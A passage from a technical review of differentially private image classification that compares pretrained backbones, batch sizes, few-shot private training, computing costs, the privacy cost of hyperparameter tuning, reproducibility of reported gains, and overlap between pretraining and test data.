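| ResNet-50x4 | JFT-300M | 68.8% | 72.7% | 82.9% |
| ResNet-152x4 | JFT-300M | 72.9% | 76.9% | 84.6% |
| ViT-Base | JFT-300M | 70.6% | 73.3% | 81.2% |
| ViT-Large | JFT-300M | 77.3% | 79.4% | 84.8% |
| ViT-Huge | JFT-300M | 80.0% | 81.4% | 86.2% |
| ViT-Huge | JFT-4B | 81.0% | 82.5% | 86.9% |

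For ViT-Large, the privacy penalty is 2.1 points against the first baseline and 7.5 against the second. The 2.1-point gap comes closer to isolating the effect of noise. The 7.5-point gap is what a data owner would give up, since without privacy there would be no reason to use such huge batches. With LAMB, increasing the batch from 131,072 to 1,048,576 images raised the private accuracy of ResNet-50x4 from 52.5% to 68.8% but lowered its non-private accuracy from 82.7% to 72.7%. Larger batches reduce the effect of the noise, but they also allow fewer training steps when the number of passes over the data is fixed.

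ResNet-152x4 and ViT-Large are the best-matched pair, because they are almost equally accurate when trained with small batches and no privacy. In private training, ViT-Large leads by 4.4 points. It also leads by 2.5 points in non-private training with the same large batches, so more than half of its advantage comes from training better with a few large steps. Noise and clipping account for the remaining 2 points or so.

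Even those 2 points may not come from the transformer design. The widened ResNet passes 8,192 features to its final layer, compared with 1,024 for ViT-Large, so private training adds noise to eight times as many weights. Mehta and colleagues did not compare backbones with equal numbers of features.

Other results also suggest that private training doesn't need a transformer. With both models pretrained on JFT-4B, the convolutional NFNet-F3 reached 86.7%, compared with ViT-Huge's best of 81.7%. But the NFNet was pretrained for two passes through the dataset instead of one, and trained privately for 1,000 steps instead of one, so this isn't a clean comparison of architectures either.

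### Larger networks

Kurakin and colleagues found that a smaller network did better when trained privately from scratch on ImageNet. Their ResNet-18 reached 3.7% accuracy at ε = 4.6 and 6.9% at ε = 13.2, while a ResNet-50 reached 2.4% and 5.0%. The ResNet-50 was more accurate only at values of ε too high to give meaningful privacy. This is weak evidence about network size, though, because both networks had very low accuracy, and De and colleagues soon did far better with a ResNet-50 variant.

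Larger pretrained backbones are usually more accurate. De and colleagues trained only the last layer, with a batch size of 1,024, and raised private ImageNet accuracy from 75.4% with NF-ResNet-50 to 79.9% with NF-ResNet-200. Mehta and colleagues found that moving from ViT-Large to ViT-Huge added 2.7 points with private training and 1.4 points in the best non-private runs. Moving from ViT-Base to ViT-Large added 6.7 points, but size was not the only difference, because ViT-Large also had twice as many passes through JFT-300M.

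Those gains came mostly from training the last layer, where a larger backbone adds few or no noisy weights. In *Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy*, Bu, Mao and Xu (2022) ran a harder test by fine-tuning whole transformers, except for a few modules their software did not support, so a larger network also received more noise. The table shows three sizes of DeiT, all pretrained on ordinary ImageNet, after one pass through CIFAR-10 at ε = 2.

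| Backbone | Weights | Private accuracy | Without privacy | Privacy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 5.5 million | 84.2% | 93.5% | 9.2 points |
| DeiT-Small | 21.7 million | 91.2% | 96.4% | 5.2 points |
| DeiT-Base | 85.8 million | 94.6% | 97.1% | 2.6 points |

DeiT-Base has sixteen times as many weights as DeiT-Tiny and loses less than a third as much accuracy to privacy. Part of the shrinking penalty is a ceiling effect, since all three models are close to perfect on CIFAR-10. But privacy also multiplies errors by a smaller factor in the larger model, 1.9 for DeiT-Base compared with 2.4 for DeiT-Tiny. Makni and colleagues also got much higher private accuracy from DeiT-Base than from DeiT-Tiny on CIFAR-100.

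However, ranking backbones after a single pass can be misleading. After one pass, BEiT-Large, a transformer with 303 million weights, reached only 93.9% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, behind the much smaller DeiT-Base. With three passes and a lower learning rate, it reached 97.1%.

### More pretraining images

Two experiments isolate the effect of more pretraining data on private ImageNet accuracy. Moving from JFT-300M to JFT-4B raised accuracy by 1.0 point for ViT-Huge and 0.9 for NF-ResNet-200. Pretraining was about equally long on both datasets, with 10 to 14 passes through JFT-300M and one through JFT-4B, so the gain comes mainly from more varied images rather than longer training.

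At a smaller scale, extra pretraining data helped much more. In the DP-FC tests by Mehta and colleagues, replacing ImageNet with ImageNet-21K, which is eleven times as large, raised ViT-Base's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.5 points without privacy and by 13.6 points at ε = 0.01, from 81.2% to 94.8%.

These results do not form a single curve of accuracy against the number of pretraining images, because other factors also varied. The JFT experiments used ImageNet as private data, while the ImageNet-21K experiment used CIFAR-10. Both ViT-Base networks made 300 passes through their pretraining data, so the ImageNet-21K backbone trained for longer than the other. It also learned to distinguish 21 times as many classes.

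### A single private step

After comparing the backbones, Mehta and colleagues changed one setting at a time of their best one, ViT-Huge pretrained on JFT-4B, which had scored 81.0% at ε = 10.

| Change | Private accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adam instead of LAMB | 81.0% |
| SGD with momentum instead of LAMB | 77.2% |
| Random starting weights in the last layer instead of zeros | chance |
| One pass instead of ten | 81.1% |
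| Clipping length 10 instead of 1 | 80.1% |
| Images 512 pixels wide instead of 384 | 79.0% |
| Images 256 pixels wide instead of 384 | 81.4% |

The last layer's initial weights can therefore make even the best backbone perform badly. If the weights start at zero, the model's ranking of the classes after one step depends only on the noisy gradient, whatever the learning rate. If they start at random values, the step must be large enough to outweigh those values.

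Since one pass did as well as ten, the team tried a single step on all 1.28 million images, with smaller images and simpler cropping. This gave 81.7% for every ε from 4 to 10, and De and colleagues quote 81.1% for the same method at ε = 1.

The mathematics shows why one step can be enough. The last layer starts with zero weights and a bias of −10, so it gives every class a probability near zero. Let $x_i$ be the feature vector of image $i$. Before clipping and noise, the step for the weights $\theta_j$ of class $j$ then points approximately along

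$$-\nabla_{\theta_j} \approx \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{class } j} x_i ,$$

the sum of the features of that class's images. After the optimizer has rescaled the entries, the model compares a new image with something like the average image of each class. If the features already cluster by class, this works well.

A rough calculation also shows why it tolerates so much noise. At ε = 1, σ is about 5.4 for a single step on the full dataset, using the approximation given earlier. ViT-Huge has 1,280 features, so the noise for one class is about 190 times as long as the clipping length. Each class has about 1,300 images, so the sum of their clipped gradients can be up to 1,300 times the clipping length. Unless the images of a class have very different features, this sum is several times as long as the noise.

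### Backbones that anyone can download

Bu and colleagues also trained their best public backbones for longer. The table lists their results alongside those for the Wide-ResNet of De and colleagues, with all layers trained.

| Backbone | Weights | Pretraining data | CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | CIFAR-100, ε = 1 | CIFAR-100, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 36.5 million | ImageNet | 94.8% | 96.6% | 67.4% | 81.8% |
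| CrossViT-Base | 104 million | ImageNet | 95.5% | 96.5% | 71.9% | 77.8% |
| BEiT-Large | 303 million | ImageNet-21K | 96.7% | 97.4% | 83.0% | 88.4% |

BEiT-Large was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, although its results are sometimes credited to ordinary ImageNet. With ordinary ImageNet pretraining, CrossViT-Base, a transformer, has no consistent advantage over the Wide-ResNet. On CIFAR-100, it is 4.5 points ahead at ε = 1 and 4 points behind at ε = 8. The two were also trained differently, CrossViT-Base on enlarged images without augmentation and the Wide-ResNet on 16 augmented copies of each small image. BEiT-Large beats CrossViT-Base by about 11 points on CIFAR-100 at both privacy budgets, but it has three times as many weights and more pretraining data.

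Comparisons like these led Mokhtari and colleagues to propose that researchers report results under four fixed categories of public data: none, ordinary ImageNet, LAION-2B (about two billion captioned web images), and any data. Results in the last category may not be comparable with one another. For LAION-2B, they recommend OpenCLIP's ViT-G/14, a 48-layer transformer with public weights. They also want zero-shot accuracy reported, since a backbone that strong may do better without private training.

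Public backbones have improved greatly since 2022. Meta trained DINOv3, for example, on about 1.7 billion unlabeled web images, over a thousand times as many as ImageNet has. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) compares DINOv3 with ImageNet weights as starting points for private training. It reports the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

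| Starting weights | Without privacy | ε near 8 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 88.8 | 76.6 | 12.2 points |
| DINOv3 | 89.5 | 77.4 | 12.1 points |
| MIMIC (chest X-rays) | 90.0 | 85.8 | 4.2 points |

DINOv3 weights scored less than a point higher than ImageNet weights, with or without privacy, and their score dropped just as much under private training. The score for weights pretrained on other medical images dropped only about a third as much. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* used two small convolutional versions of DINOv3, ConvNeXt-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Small, and likewise found that the kind of image in the pretraining data mattered more than the training method. These small versions may not retain everything the largest DINOv3 transformers learned, so a larger one might do better on the same X-rays.

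## How much private data, computing and tuning the method needs

De and colleagues called their results a significant step towards practically useful private image classification. They used private datasets with hundreds or thousands of images per class, and the stated ε does not include the privacy loss from their many trial runs. A data owner with a small dataset and one graphics processor (GPU) may get much worse results.

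### Private training on a few images per class

In *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification*, Marlon Tobaben, Aliaksandra Shysheya and colleagues measured how accuracy depends on the amount of private data. They trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-Base, both pretrained on ImageNet-21K, on 1 to 500 private images per class from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house-number digits cropped from street photographs). They compared training only the last layer, the last layer plus FiLM adapters (which rescale and shift signals inside the frozen backbone), and the whole network.

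To match the accuracy of an ordinary model trained on five or ten images per class, a private model needed on average about 4 to 8 times as many images at ε = 8 and 20 to 35 times as many at ε = 1. At ε = 1, the multiplier was about 20 when only the last layer was tuned and 35 when the whole network was tuned.

A last layer trained on ViT-Base features reached 78.7% accuracy with ten CIFAR-100 images per class and no privacy. Interpolating between the private results, the same accuracy would take about 40 images per class at ε = 8 and about 200 at ε = 1. The ratio of images needed with privacy to images needed without it doesn't seem to shrink for larger datasets. With FiLM, 25 images per class gave 89.4% without privacy, and matching that at ε = 1 took 500 per class.

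The approximation for ε given earlier gives a similar result. Lowering ε from 8 to 1 takes roughly seven times the noise. The sum of the gradients over the dataset grows in proportion to the number of images, so about seven times as many images should offset the added noise. The measured multiplier grew about fivefold, from 6 to 30.

This also helps explain why privacy seems to reduce accuracy so little on the standard benchmarks. Without privacy, increasing the CIFAR-10 training set from 100 to 500 images per class improved the accuracy of a fully fine-tuned ViT-Base by only half a point. The full dataset has 5,000 images per class, far more than non-private training on these features needs, so private training can use the extra images to reduce the effect of the noise.

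Tobaben and colleagues set δ to one divided by the number of images, which is loose for small datasets. A procedure that published one randomly chosen training image would satisfy the definition of differential privacy with that δ, even at ε = 0. DP-SGD does not publish training images, but a smaller δ would require more noise and so probably more images.

### Easy and difficult transfers

The same paper defines a measure of how hard it is to adapt a backbone to a new dataset. Transfer difficulty is the relative accuracy that an ordinary model loses when it trains only the last layer:

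$$\text{TD} = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{all layers}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{last layer}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{all layers}}} .$$

With ViT-Base, the score is 1.0 for CIFAR-10, 7.8 for CIFAR-100 and 52.9 for SVHN. The frozen features already separate ships from cats, but they separate 3s from 8s poorly.

Private accuracy differed just as sharply between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. With 100 images per class, ViT-Base got over 90% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, using 2% of the training set. On SVHN it got just over 20%, even at the looser ε = 2, although fine-tuning the whole network without privacy reached 91%. With 500 images per class, the best SVHN result at ε = 1 was still only 43.7%.

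Despite this, the multiplier was about the same for all three datasets. But the accuracy to match on SVHN was very low. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole ViT-Base on ten SVHN images per class reached 28.4%, so a private model could match it and still be useless.

A low score means that training the whole network adds little, either because the frozen features are excellent or because neither method learns anything. One dataset of eye scans scores 0.2 because every classifier predicts the most common class.

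### A thousand images in total

Tobaben and colleagues also tested on VTAB-1k, a benchmark of 19 varied datasets with 1,000 training images each. The table shows some of their results for a last layer trained on ViT-Base.

| Dataset | Classes | Transfer difficulty | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 102 | 0.4 | 20.8% | 79.9% | 93.3% |
| Flowers102 | 102 | 0.2 | 13.7% | 93.5% | 99.3% |
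| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 1.7 | 81.3% | 91.6% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 7.8 | 7.0% | 49.9% | 77.6% |
| SVHN | 10 | 52.9 | 23.3% | 35.3% | 43.1% |

Caltech101 and EuroSAT are both easy transfer tasks, but at ε = 1 the privacy penalty is 72.5 points on Caltech101 and 13.3 on EuroSAT. The likely reason is that Caltech101 has about ten images per class, while EuroSAT has about a hundred. With only ten examples per class, good features can't make up for the noise that ε = 1 requires.

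The averages over all 19 datasets show how the two backbones compare.

| Backbone | Trained part | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Last layer | 27.6% | 48.1% | 58.9% |
| ResNet-50 | FiLM and last layer | 27.9% | 49.2% | 66.7% |
| ResNet-50 | All layers | 20.8% | 36.4% | 71.7% |
| ViT-Base | Last layer | 29.4% | 50.8% | 59.9% |
| ViT-Base | FiLM and last layer | 28.8% | 53.6% | 68.9% |
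| ViT-Base | All layers | 26.1% | 51.8% | 71.3% |

When only the last layer or FiLM is trained, ViT-Base leads the ResNet by 1 to 4 points with privacy. When all layers are trained, the ResNet is slightly ahead without privacy but 15 points behind at ε = 8. The number of weights can't explain this drop, since ViT-Base has nearly four times as many as the ResNet.

Training all layers gave the best average accuracy without privacy and the worst at ε = 1. FiLM was the most reliable choice overall, and its advantage grew with more data. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 1, with 500 images per class, FiLM on the ResNet-50 reached 80.1% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for training only the last layer and 62.4% for training all layers.

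Small datasets are also the ones that most need protection. Tobaben and colleagues ran a strong membership inference attack on ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ten CIFAR-100 images per class. The attack identified 82.2% of the training images when the last layer was trained without privacy, while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of other images. At the same false-positive rate, it identified 0.3% of the training images for a FiLM model trained at ε = 2. But that model was only 9.3% accurate, compared with 71.8% without privacy.

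Pooling data from many people can help. In federated training, each user's device computes updates locally and sends them to a server. One test used FLAIR, a collection of photographs from about 50,000 users, with a guarantee of ε = 2 for each user rather than each image. FiLM on a pretrained ResNet-18 reached an average precision of 51.9%, compared with 44.3% in earlier work that trained every layer. Each device also sent only about 17,000 numbers per round instead of more than 11 million.

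### Computing time and memory

The separate gradients that slowed De and colleagues' ResNet-50 variant about ninefold also take up a lot of memory. For a network with 25 million weights, a batch of 4,096 separate gradients would fill about 410 gigabytes, so software usually processes the batch in small groups and adds the noise at the end.

A technique called ghost clipping avoids storing the gradients, because clipping requires only their lengths. If a linear layer receives the input vector $a$, and $u$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, then the gradient for its weights has length

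$$\lVert \nabla_W \rVert = \lVert a \rVert \cdot \lVert u \rVert .$$

The software gets these lengths from one backward pass, multiplies each image's loss by its clipping factor, and runs a second backward pass that produces the sum of the clipped gradients directly. The formula for the lengths is longer for transformer layers because they process many patches per image. According to *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026), such methods bring the amount of computing DP-SGD needs closer to that of ordinary training.

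Measured slowdowns from private training depend heavily on the architecture. *Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (2024) reports that unoptimized DP-SGD takes 2.6 to 3.2 times as long as ordinary training for vision transformers and 4 to 8 times as long for ResNets. Faster clipping and other optimizations made DP-SGD about as fast as unoptimized ordinary training. Private training also scaled better than ordinary training on up to 80 GPUs.

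In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) timed one pass through CIFAR-10 on a single A100 data-centre GPU.

| Training | Ordinary | DP-SGD | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-16-4, from scratch | 10.6 seconds | 90.6 seconds | 8.5 times |
| ViT-Base, fine-tuned | 389 seconds | 571 seconds | 1.5 times |

Averaging over augmented copies of each image, as De and colleagues do, made private training from scratch another 11 times slower. At that speed, the 200 passes that Bao and Bindschaedler used would take about 55 hours, compared with 35 minutes for ordinary training. Their recipe reached 77.8% accuracy at ε = 8. Two private passes with a pretrained ViT-Base reached 97.3% at ε = 1 and would take about 19 minutes at the speed in the table. Pretraining therefore improves accuracy and saves a great deal of computing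 for a data owner who can download the backbone, though the pretraining itself also required computing.

De and colleagues found that large batches improve accuracy but, beyond a certain size, also need more passes through the data, which offsets some of the saving in computing. With a frozen backbone this hardly matters, since the features of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images from a ViT-Base take up only about 150 megabytes. In *DP-RAFT*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2022) extracted the features once and then trained a linear layer on the entire dataset at every step. They state that anyone can reproduce their main results in minutes. Their best backbone, a BEiTv2 transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, reached 99.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, the same as without privacy, and 89.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 91.6% without privacy.

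### What the stated ε leaves out

In most papers, ε covers only the final run, not the trial runs used to choose its settings. But those settings also depend on the private data, so they can reveal information that the noise in the final run doesn't hide. In *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, Papernot and Steinke (2021) showed that this can happen when settings are chosen from non-private trial runs.

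Tobaben and colleagues ran 20 tuning trials for each configuration and did not include them in the privacy loss they reported. Bao and Bindschaedler examined 11 papers with record results and credited only three with accounting for the privacy loss from tuning. One of the three is by De and colleagues, who say they did not account for it.

Suppose an owner makes 20 trial runs and a final one, each with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Adding the ε values gives 21. In the approximation used earlier, $r^2$ adds up across runs, which gives a total ε of about 4.9. This total leaves out the privacy loss from comparing the models' accuracies on private images, but adding a little noise to the scores keeps that loss small.

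Papernot and Steinke analysed a tuning method with lower privacy loss. The data owner draws the number of trials at random, trains each candidate privately, and releases only the best one. The total privacy loss can be as low as two to three times that of a single run, according to *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026). *Adapting to Linear Separable Subsets with Large-Margin in Differentially Private Learning* (2025) notes that this loss grows only logarithmically with the number of trials.

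The accuracy lost by counting tuning toward the privacy budget depends on the backbone and the data, and is larger where private training already works poorly. An owner who wants a total of ε = 1 would have to train each candidate at 0.5 or less. For the NFNet-F3 of De and colleagues, halving ε from 1 to 0.5 lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points. For the much smaller ViT-Tiny, Rehn and colleagues report figures that imply a loss of about 3 points on CIFAR-100 and more than 10 on the scene photographs of SUN397.

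Koskela and Kulkarni (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, point out that these searches still raise ε considerably and need a full training run for each candidate. They tune on a random subset of the private data and extrapolate the best settings to the full dataset, which reduces both the privacy loss and the computing needed.

Panda and colleagues found that the best total step size (the learning rate times the number of steps) grows roughly in proportion to ε, so an owner can search at a very small ε and scale the result up. By the same approximation as before, ten trials at ε = 0.1 would leave about 0.95 of a total budget of ε = 1 for the final run. However, their 99.0% is the best result from a grid search, so it shows what good settings can achieve rather than what an owner would get after using part of the privacy budget to find them.

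The backbone is also a setting to choose, and which one performs better can depend on ε. On CIFAR-100, a BEiT transformer reached 72.4% and BEiTv2 63.3% at ε = 0.1, but BEiTv2 was ahead by 2.5 points at ε = 1. ImageNet accuracy did not reliably identify the best backbone for a task, although looking it up uses no privacy budget.

*Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) transfers settings from small trial networks to a large one. The conversion does not add to the privacy loss because it uses only the architectures and privacy parameters, but any trials on private data do. The paper therefore reports the privacy loss from the search separately from that of the final training.

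Batch sampling can also make a stated ε too low. The usual accounting assumes independent random sampling, but according to *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024), almost all deep-learning systems shuffle the data and process it in fixed-size batches. Many researchers who train this way still report the ε for independent sampling, and recent analysis has cast serious doubt on this practice.

### Why fixed settings don't carry over

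Data owners could copy settings from published work instead of searching for their own. Rehn and colleagues tested this in October 2025 with large grid searches over the learning rate, batch size and clipping length. They trained FiLM adapters on ViT-Tiny, ViT-Base and ResNet-50 backbones, and found that no single clipping length or batch size worked best in every case.

Earlier theory implied that stronger privacy calls for a smaller clipping length $C$, because the noise is proportional to $C$. In these experiments, the best $C$ was often larger at small ε, and larger for ViT-Tiny than for ViT-Base. Rehn and colleagues explain this by deriving the $C$ that brings the noisy gradient closest to the true one:

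$$C^* = \frac{N^{\top}G}{N^{\top}N + \sigma^2 d} .$$

$G$ is the sum of the gradients long enough to be clipped, $N$ is the sum of the same gradients after scaling each to length 1, and $d$ is the number of trained weights. More noise raises $\sigma$, which lowers $C^*$. But it also leaves more images unlearned, and their longer gradients raise $C^*$. A weak backbone also raises $C^*$ by leaving more images unlearned.

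The clipping length $C$ also affects easy and hard images differently. A small $C$ leaves the short gradients of images the network already classifies well nearly intact, but cuts the long gradients of difficult images. On SUN397, lowering $C$ from 1 to 0.1 slightly helped the easy classes and badly hurt the hard ones, while raising it to 42 did the reverse.

Automatic clipping removes the need to choose $C$ by scaling every gradient to nearly the same length, which amounts to using a very small $C$. The table compares its accuracy with that of tuned clipping on ViT-Tiny, averaged over classes.

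| Dataset | ε | Automatic clipping | Tuned clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 0.5 | 40.3% | 43.0% |
| SUN397 | 1 | 51.0% | 53.6% |
| SUN397 | 8 | 65.0% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 78.1% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 84.6% | 84.7% |

The claim by De and colleagues that small clipping lengths work about equally well seems to hold for easy problems but not for hard ones. Even on hard problems, tuning the clipping length can lose more accuracy than it gains. On SUN397 at ε = 1, tuning gains 2.6 points, but halving ε to leave privacy budget for the search would lose four times as much. Tuning is mainly worthwhile for an owner who already uses some of the privacy budget to tune the learning rate, since trying a few more candidates adds little privacy loss. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) likewise describes searches for the clipping length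 $C$ as expensive and reports that their results often don't transfer to other datasets or architectures.

The usual advice to make batches as large as possible assumes a fixed number of steps, so a larger batch takes more computing. Rehn and colleagues instead fixed the number of passes through the data. They found that accuracy then depends on the accumulated noise, $\sigma\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ steps, as long as training takes enough steps. ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-100 needed about 20 steps, which limits the batch to 20,000 images when training makes eight passes. At small ε, the accumulated noise hardly changes across a wide range of batch sizes, so moderate batches can do better than huge ones. A data owner can calculate this noise without using the private data, although the minimum number of steps varies between datasets.

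### Which published gains hold up

Bao and Bindschaedler also reran 11 methods for private image classification whose papers had claimed record results, including those of De, Sander, Tang, and Tramèr and Boneh. Their results in the original settings were consistent with all 11 papers. When they changed the dataset, architecture or privacy budget, seven methods achieved the full improvement claimed.

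The count of seven is a little high. It includes a method by Bao himself and a sparse fine-tuning method that, on three datasets its inventors had not tried, did no better than training the last layer. But one of the four failures is a form of ghost clipping, which Bao and Bindschaedler judged by accuracy. Ghost clipping computes the same update as ordinary clipping with less memory, so there is no reason to expect it to be more accurate.

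Some gains nearly disappeared at small privacy budgets. With a Wide-ResNet trained from scratch, De and colleagues' recipe raised accuracy by 6.1 points at ε = 8, 3.3 at ε = 1 and 0.2 at ε = 0.1. Combining methods often did not improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

One comparison tested several choices of which weights to train in a pretrained ViT-Base, using six datasets and five passes over the data. Training only the last layer did reasonably well on all six. On Caltech-256, which has many classes, it reached 80.7%, while training the whole network reached 30.6%. On EuroSAT, training the whole network did better by 1.6 points. *Fine-Tuning with Differential Privacy Necessitates an Additional Hyperparameter Search* had recommended training the first and last layers together, but in these tests that was no better than training the last layer alone. Five passes may be too few for training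 the whole network on the harder datasets, so these results are better evidence that training only the last layer is a safe choice than that it is the best one.

Random variation between training runs makes small gains hard to trust. Bao and Bindschaedler trained the same Wide-ResNet from scratch 500 times at ε = 4, changing only the random seed, and accuracy ranged from 57.9% to 63.5%. In 500 runs with a pretrained ViT-Base at the same ε, it ranged from 97.8% to 98.1%. Pretraining thus makes the accuracy of a single private run much more predictable, at least on CIFAR-10.

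They also simulated a dishonest comparison by presenting the best three of ten fine-tuning runs at ε = 1 as a "new method" and three random runs of the same model as the baseline. In 397 of 1,000 simulations, the "new method" counted as better under a common test, which checks whether the two averages differ by more than their combined standard deviations. In private training, choosing a favourable seed also weakens the privacy guarantee, because the seed determines the noise, and an attacker who can work out how someone chose the seed knows more about that noise than the proof allows.

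## Overlap between pretraining data and evaluation data

Nearly all results so far come from networks pretrained on web photographs and then tested on other web photographs that stand in for private data. Critics use "overlap" or "contamination" for several different problems with this. If a private training image is also in the public set, the privacy guarantee fails for the person in it. If a test image is in the public set, the measured accuracy may be too high. Even if the two collections share no images, they can share classes and sources, so the results may not carry over to data very different from web photographs. Removing duplicates reduces the number of shared images but leaves the shared classes.

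### A private image that is also public

Suppose a clinic trains privately on a dataset $D$ that includes a patient's photograph $x$. The patient also posted $x$ online, and it ended up in the public set $P$. Pretraining on $P$ adds no noise and produces weights $w(P)$, from which DP-SGD starts. The privacy proof compares two runs that differ only in the private data:

$$M(D,\, w(P)) \quad \text{and} \quad M(D \setminus \{x\},\, w(P)).$$

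But the patient cares about how the model differs from one that never used the photograph, which is $M(D \setminus \{x\},\, w(P \setminus \{x\}))$. Now the starting weights differ too, and no noise hides the difference. With a linear probe, the clinic publishes the backbone unchanged from pretraining. If pretraining is deterministic and leaving out $x$ changes even one weight, the backbone $w(P)$ appears with probability 1 when the photograph was used and 0 when it wasn't. Differential privacy would then require $1 \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot 0 + \delta$, which is false for every ε unless δ is 1. A real attacker would more likely look for signs that the backbone had memorized the photograph, and private training isn't designed to remove them.

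The model can reveal the photograph itself, but it still doesn't reveal whether the clinic had it, because the public set is the same either way.

De and colleagues ran into this problem when they pretrained on JFT-300M and treated ImageNet as private. For the first version of their paper, they removed duplicates of ImageNet's validation images from JFT-300M but mistakenly left in duplicates of ImageNet's training images. The mistake undermined the privacy guarantee but did not directly inflate the test accuracy. When they repeated the experiments after removing exact and near-duplicates of all ImageNet and Places-365 images, several results improved, so the leftover duplicates don't seem to have been an important source of accuracy. They believe the results improved because the removal process also discards low-quality images.

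Removing duplicates can also leak information. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that the analysis of DP-SGD covers the training steps but not a filter applied before them. If the filter depends on private data, changing one private record can change its output. The paper's example is removing duplicates within the private data, but the argument also seems to apply to cleaning a public set. If the clinic deletes every public image that resembles a private one and then pretrains, the backbone depends on the private images with no noise to hide it. A single private image could also cause dozens of public copies to be deleted. If an attacker knows that a picture was in the original public set and finds no trace of it in the backbone, this is a hint that the clinic holds a copy.

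This doesn't matter for ImageNet, where nothing is secret. A clinic could instead compare each private image with a fixed public set and drop the private images that match. Adding or removing one private record then changes the filtered dataset by at most one record, so the guarantee of DP-SGD still holds. This filtering is also the practical choice for an owner who downloads a finished backbone and can't repeat the pretraining. It can't make the public copies private again, but it shows the owner which people the guarantee would not have protected.

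Copies within the private data weaken the guarantee as well. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) warns that exact or near-duplicates can have a large cumulative effect on a model even under a strong guarantee. If a photograph is in the dataset three times, removing all three copies can change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to about $e^{3\varepsilon}$. At ε = 1, that factor is about 20, compared with 2.7 for a single copy.

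### Finding near-duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find, but websites crop, resize and recompress images. A search for near-duplicates usually has four steps.

1. Use a network to turn every image in both collections into features.
2. For each private or test image, find the public images with the most similar features.
3. Flag the pairs whose similarity is above a threshold.
4. Inspect the flagged pairs by eye, if there are few enough.

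Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025, *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*) searched seven popular datasets this way. They counted two images as identical if the cosine similarity of their features was at least 0.98, and nearly identical if it was between 0.95 and 0.98. Every test set they examined shared images with the pretraining datasets. The overlap rates were mostly below 3% for identical images and reached 7% for nearly identical ones.

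They call these counts conservative, and the search does miss many altered copies. When they rotated, cropped, blurred or recoloured 5,000 photographs and searched for the originals, the 0.95 threshold caught only 16% of the altered copies, although it caught every unaltered one. But the counts could also include false matches. In the same test, at most about 2 in 10 million pairs of different photographs passed the threshold. LAION, the largest dataset in the study, has over 400 million images, so even one false match per billion pairs would wrongly flag about a third of all test images.

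The choice of features also affects duplicate detection. Ramos and colleagues used features from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match 400 million web images with their captions, partly because LAION comes with them already computed. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that CLIP's developers had tried its features for finding duplicates and given up on them. The features mostly capture what an image shows, so those of two different footballs, or two flowers of the same species, could be almost identical. Copies of the same furry or striped image could also have quite different features if different software had resized them.

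CLIP's developers trained a separate ResNet-50 to detect duplicates. They cropped, zoomed, stretched, recompressed and recoloured about 30 million images, and trained the network to give each image and its altered copy similar features and other images different ones. They then inspected the matches and set a similarity threshold for each test set by hand.

Checking flagged pairs by eye can greatly change the number of copies counted. In *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026), a copy-detection network flagged 1,195 pairs between a web training set and 25,417 evaluation images, but inspection confirmed only 15 copies.

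### How much shared test images raise accuracy

Let $p$ be the share of test images that have a copy in the public set, $a_{\text{copy}}$ the accuracy on those images, and $a_{\text{clean}}$ the accuracy on the rest. The overall accuracy exceeds the clean accuracy by

$$p\,(a_{\text{copy}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \le p\,(1 - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

A few copies of test images in the pretraining data can't raise a good classifier's accuracy by much, even if it has memorized every one. If 2% of the test images have copies and the clean accuracy is 90%, the increase is at most 0.2 points.

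*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) searched ImageNet's training set for CIFAR images, and is the most relevant audit for private training with ImageNet backbones. It used a matching threshold that accepted some false matches to miss very few copies. It found copies of 137 CIFAR-10 test images and 229 CIFAR-100 test images, out of 10,000 in each test set. A large network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned without privacy scored 98.04% on the full CIFAR-10 test set and 98.02% with the copies removed.

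The formula also gives a limit for private training. De and colleagues reached 70.3% on CIFAR-100 at ε = 1. Even if their network classified all 229 copies correctly, its accuracy on the other test images would be about 69.6%. On CIFAR-10, where they reached 94.8% at the same ε, the difference would be less than 0.1 points. Pretraining raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 38 points, so shared test images explain almost none of the gain.

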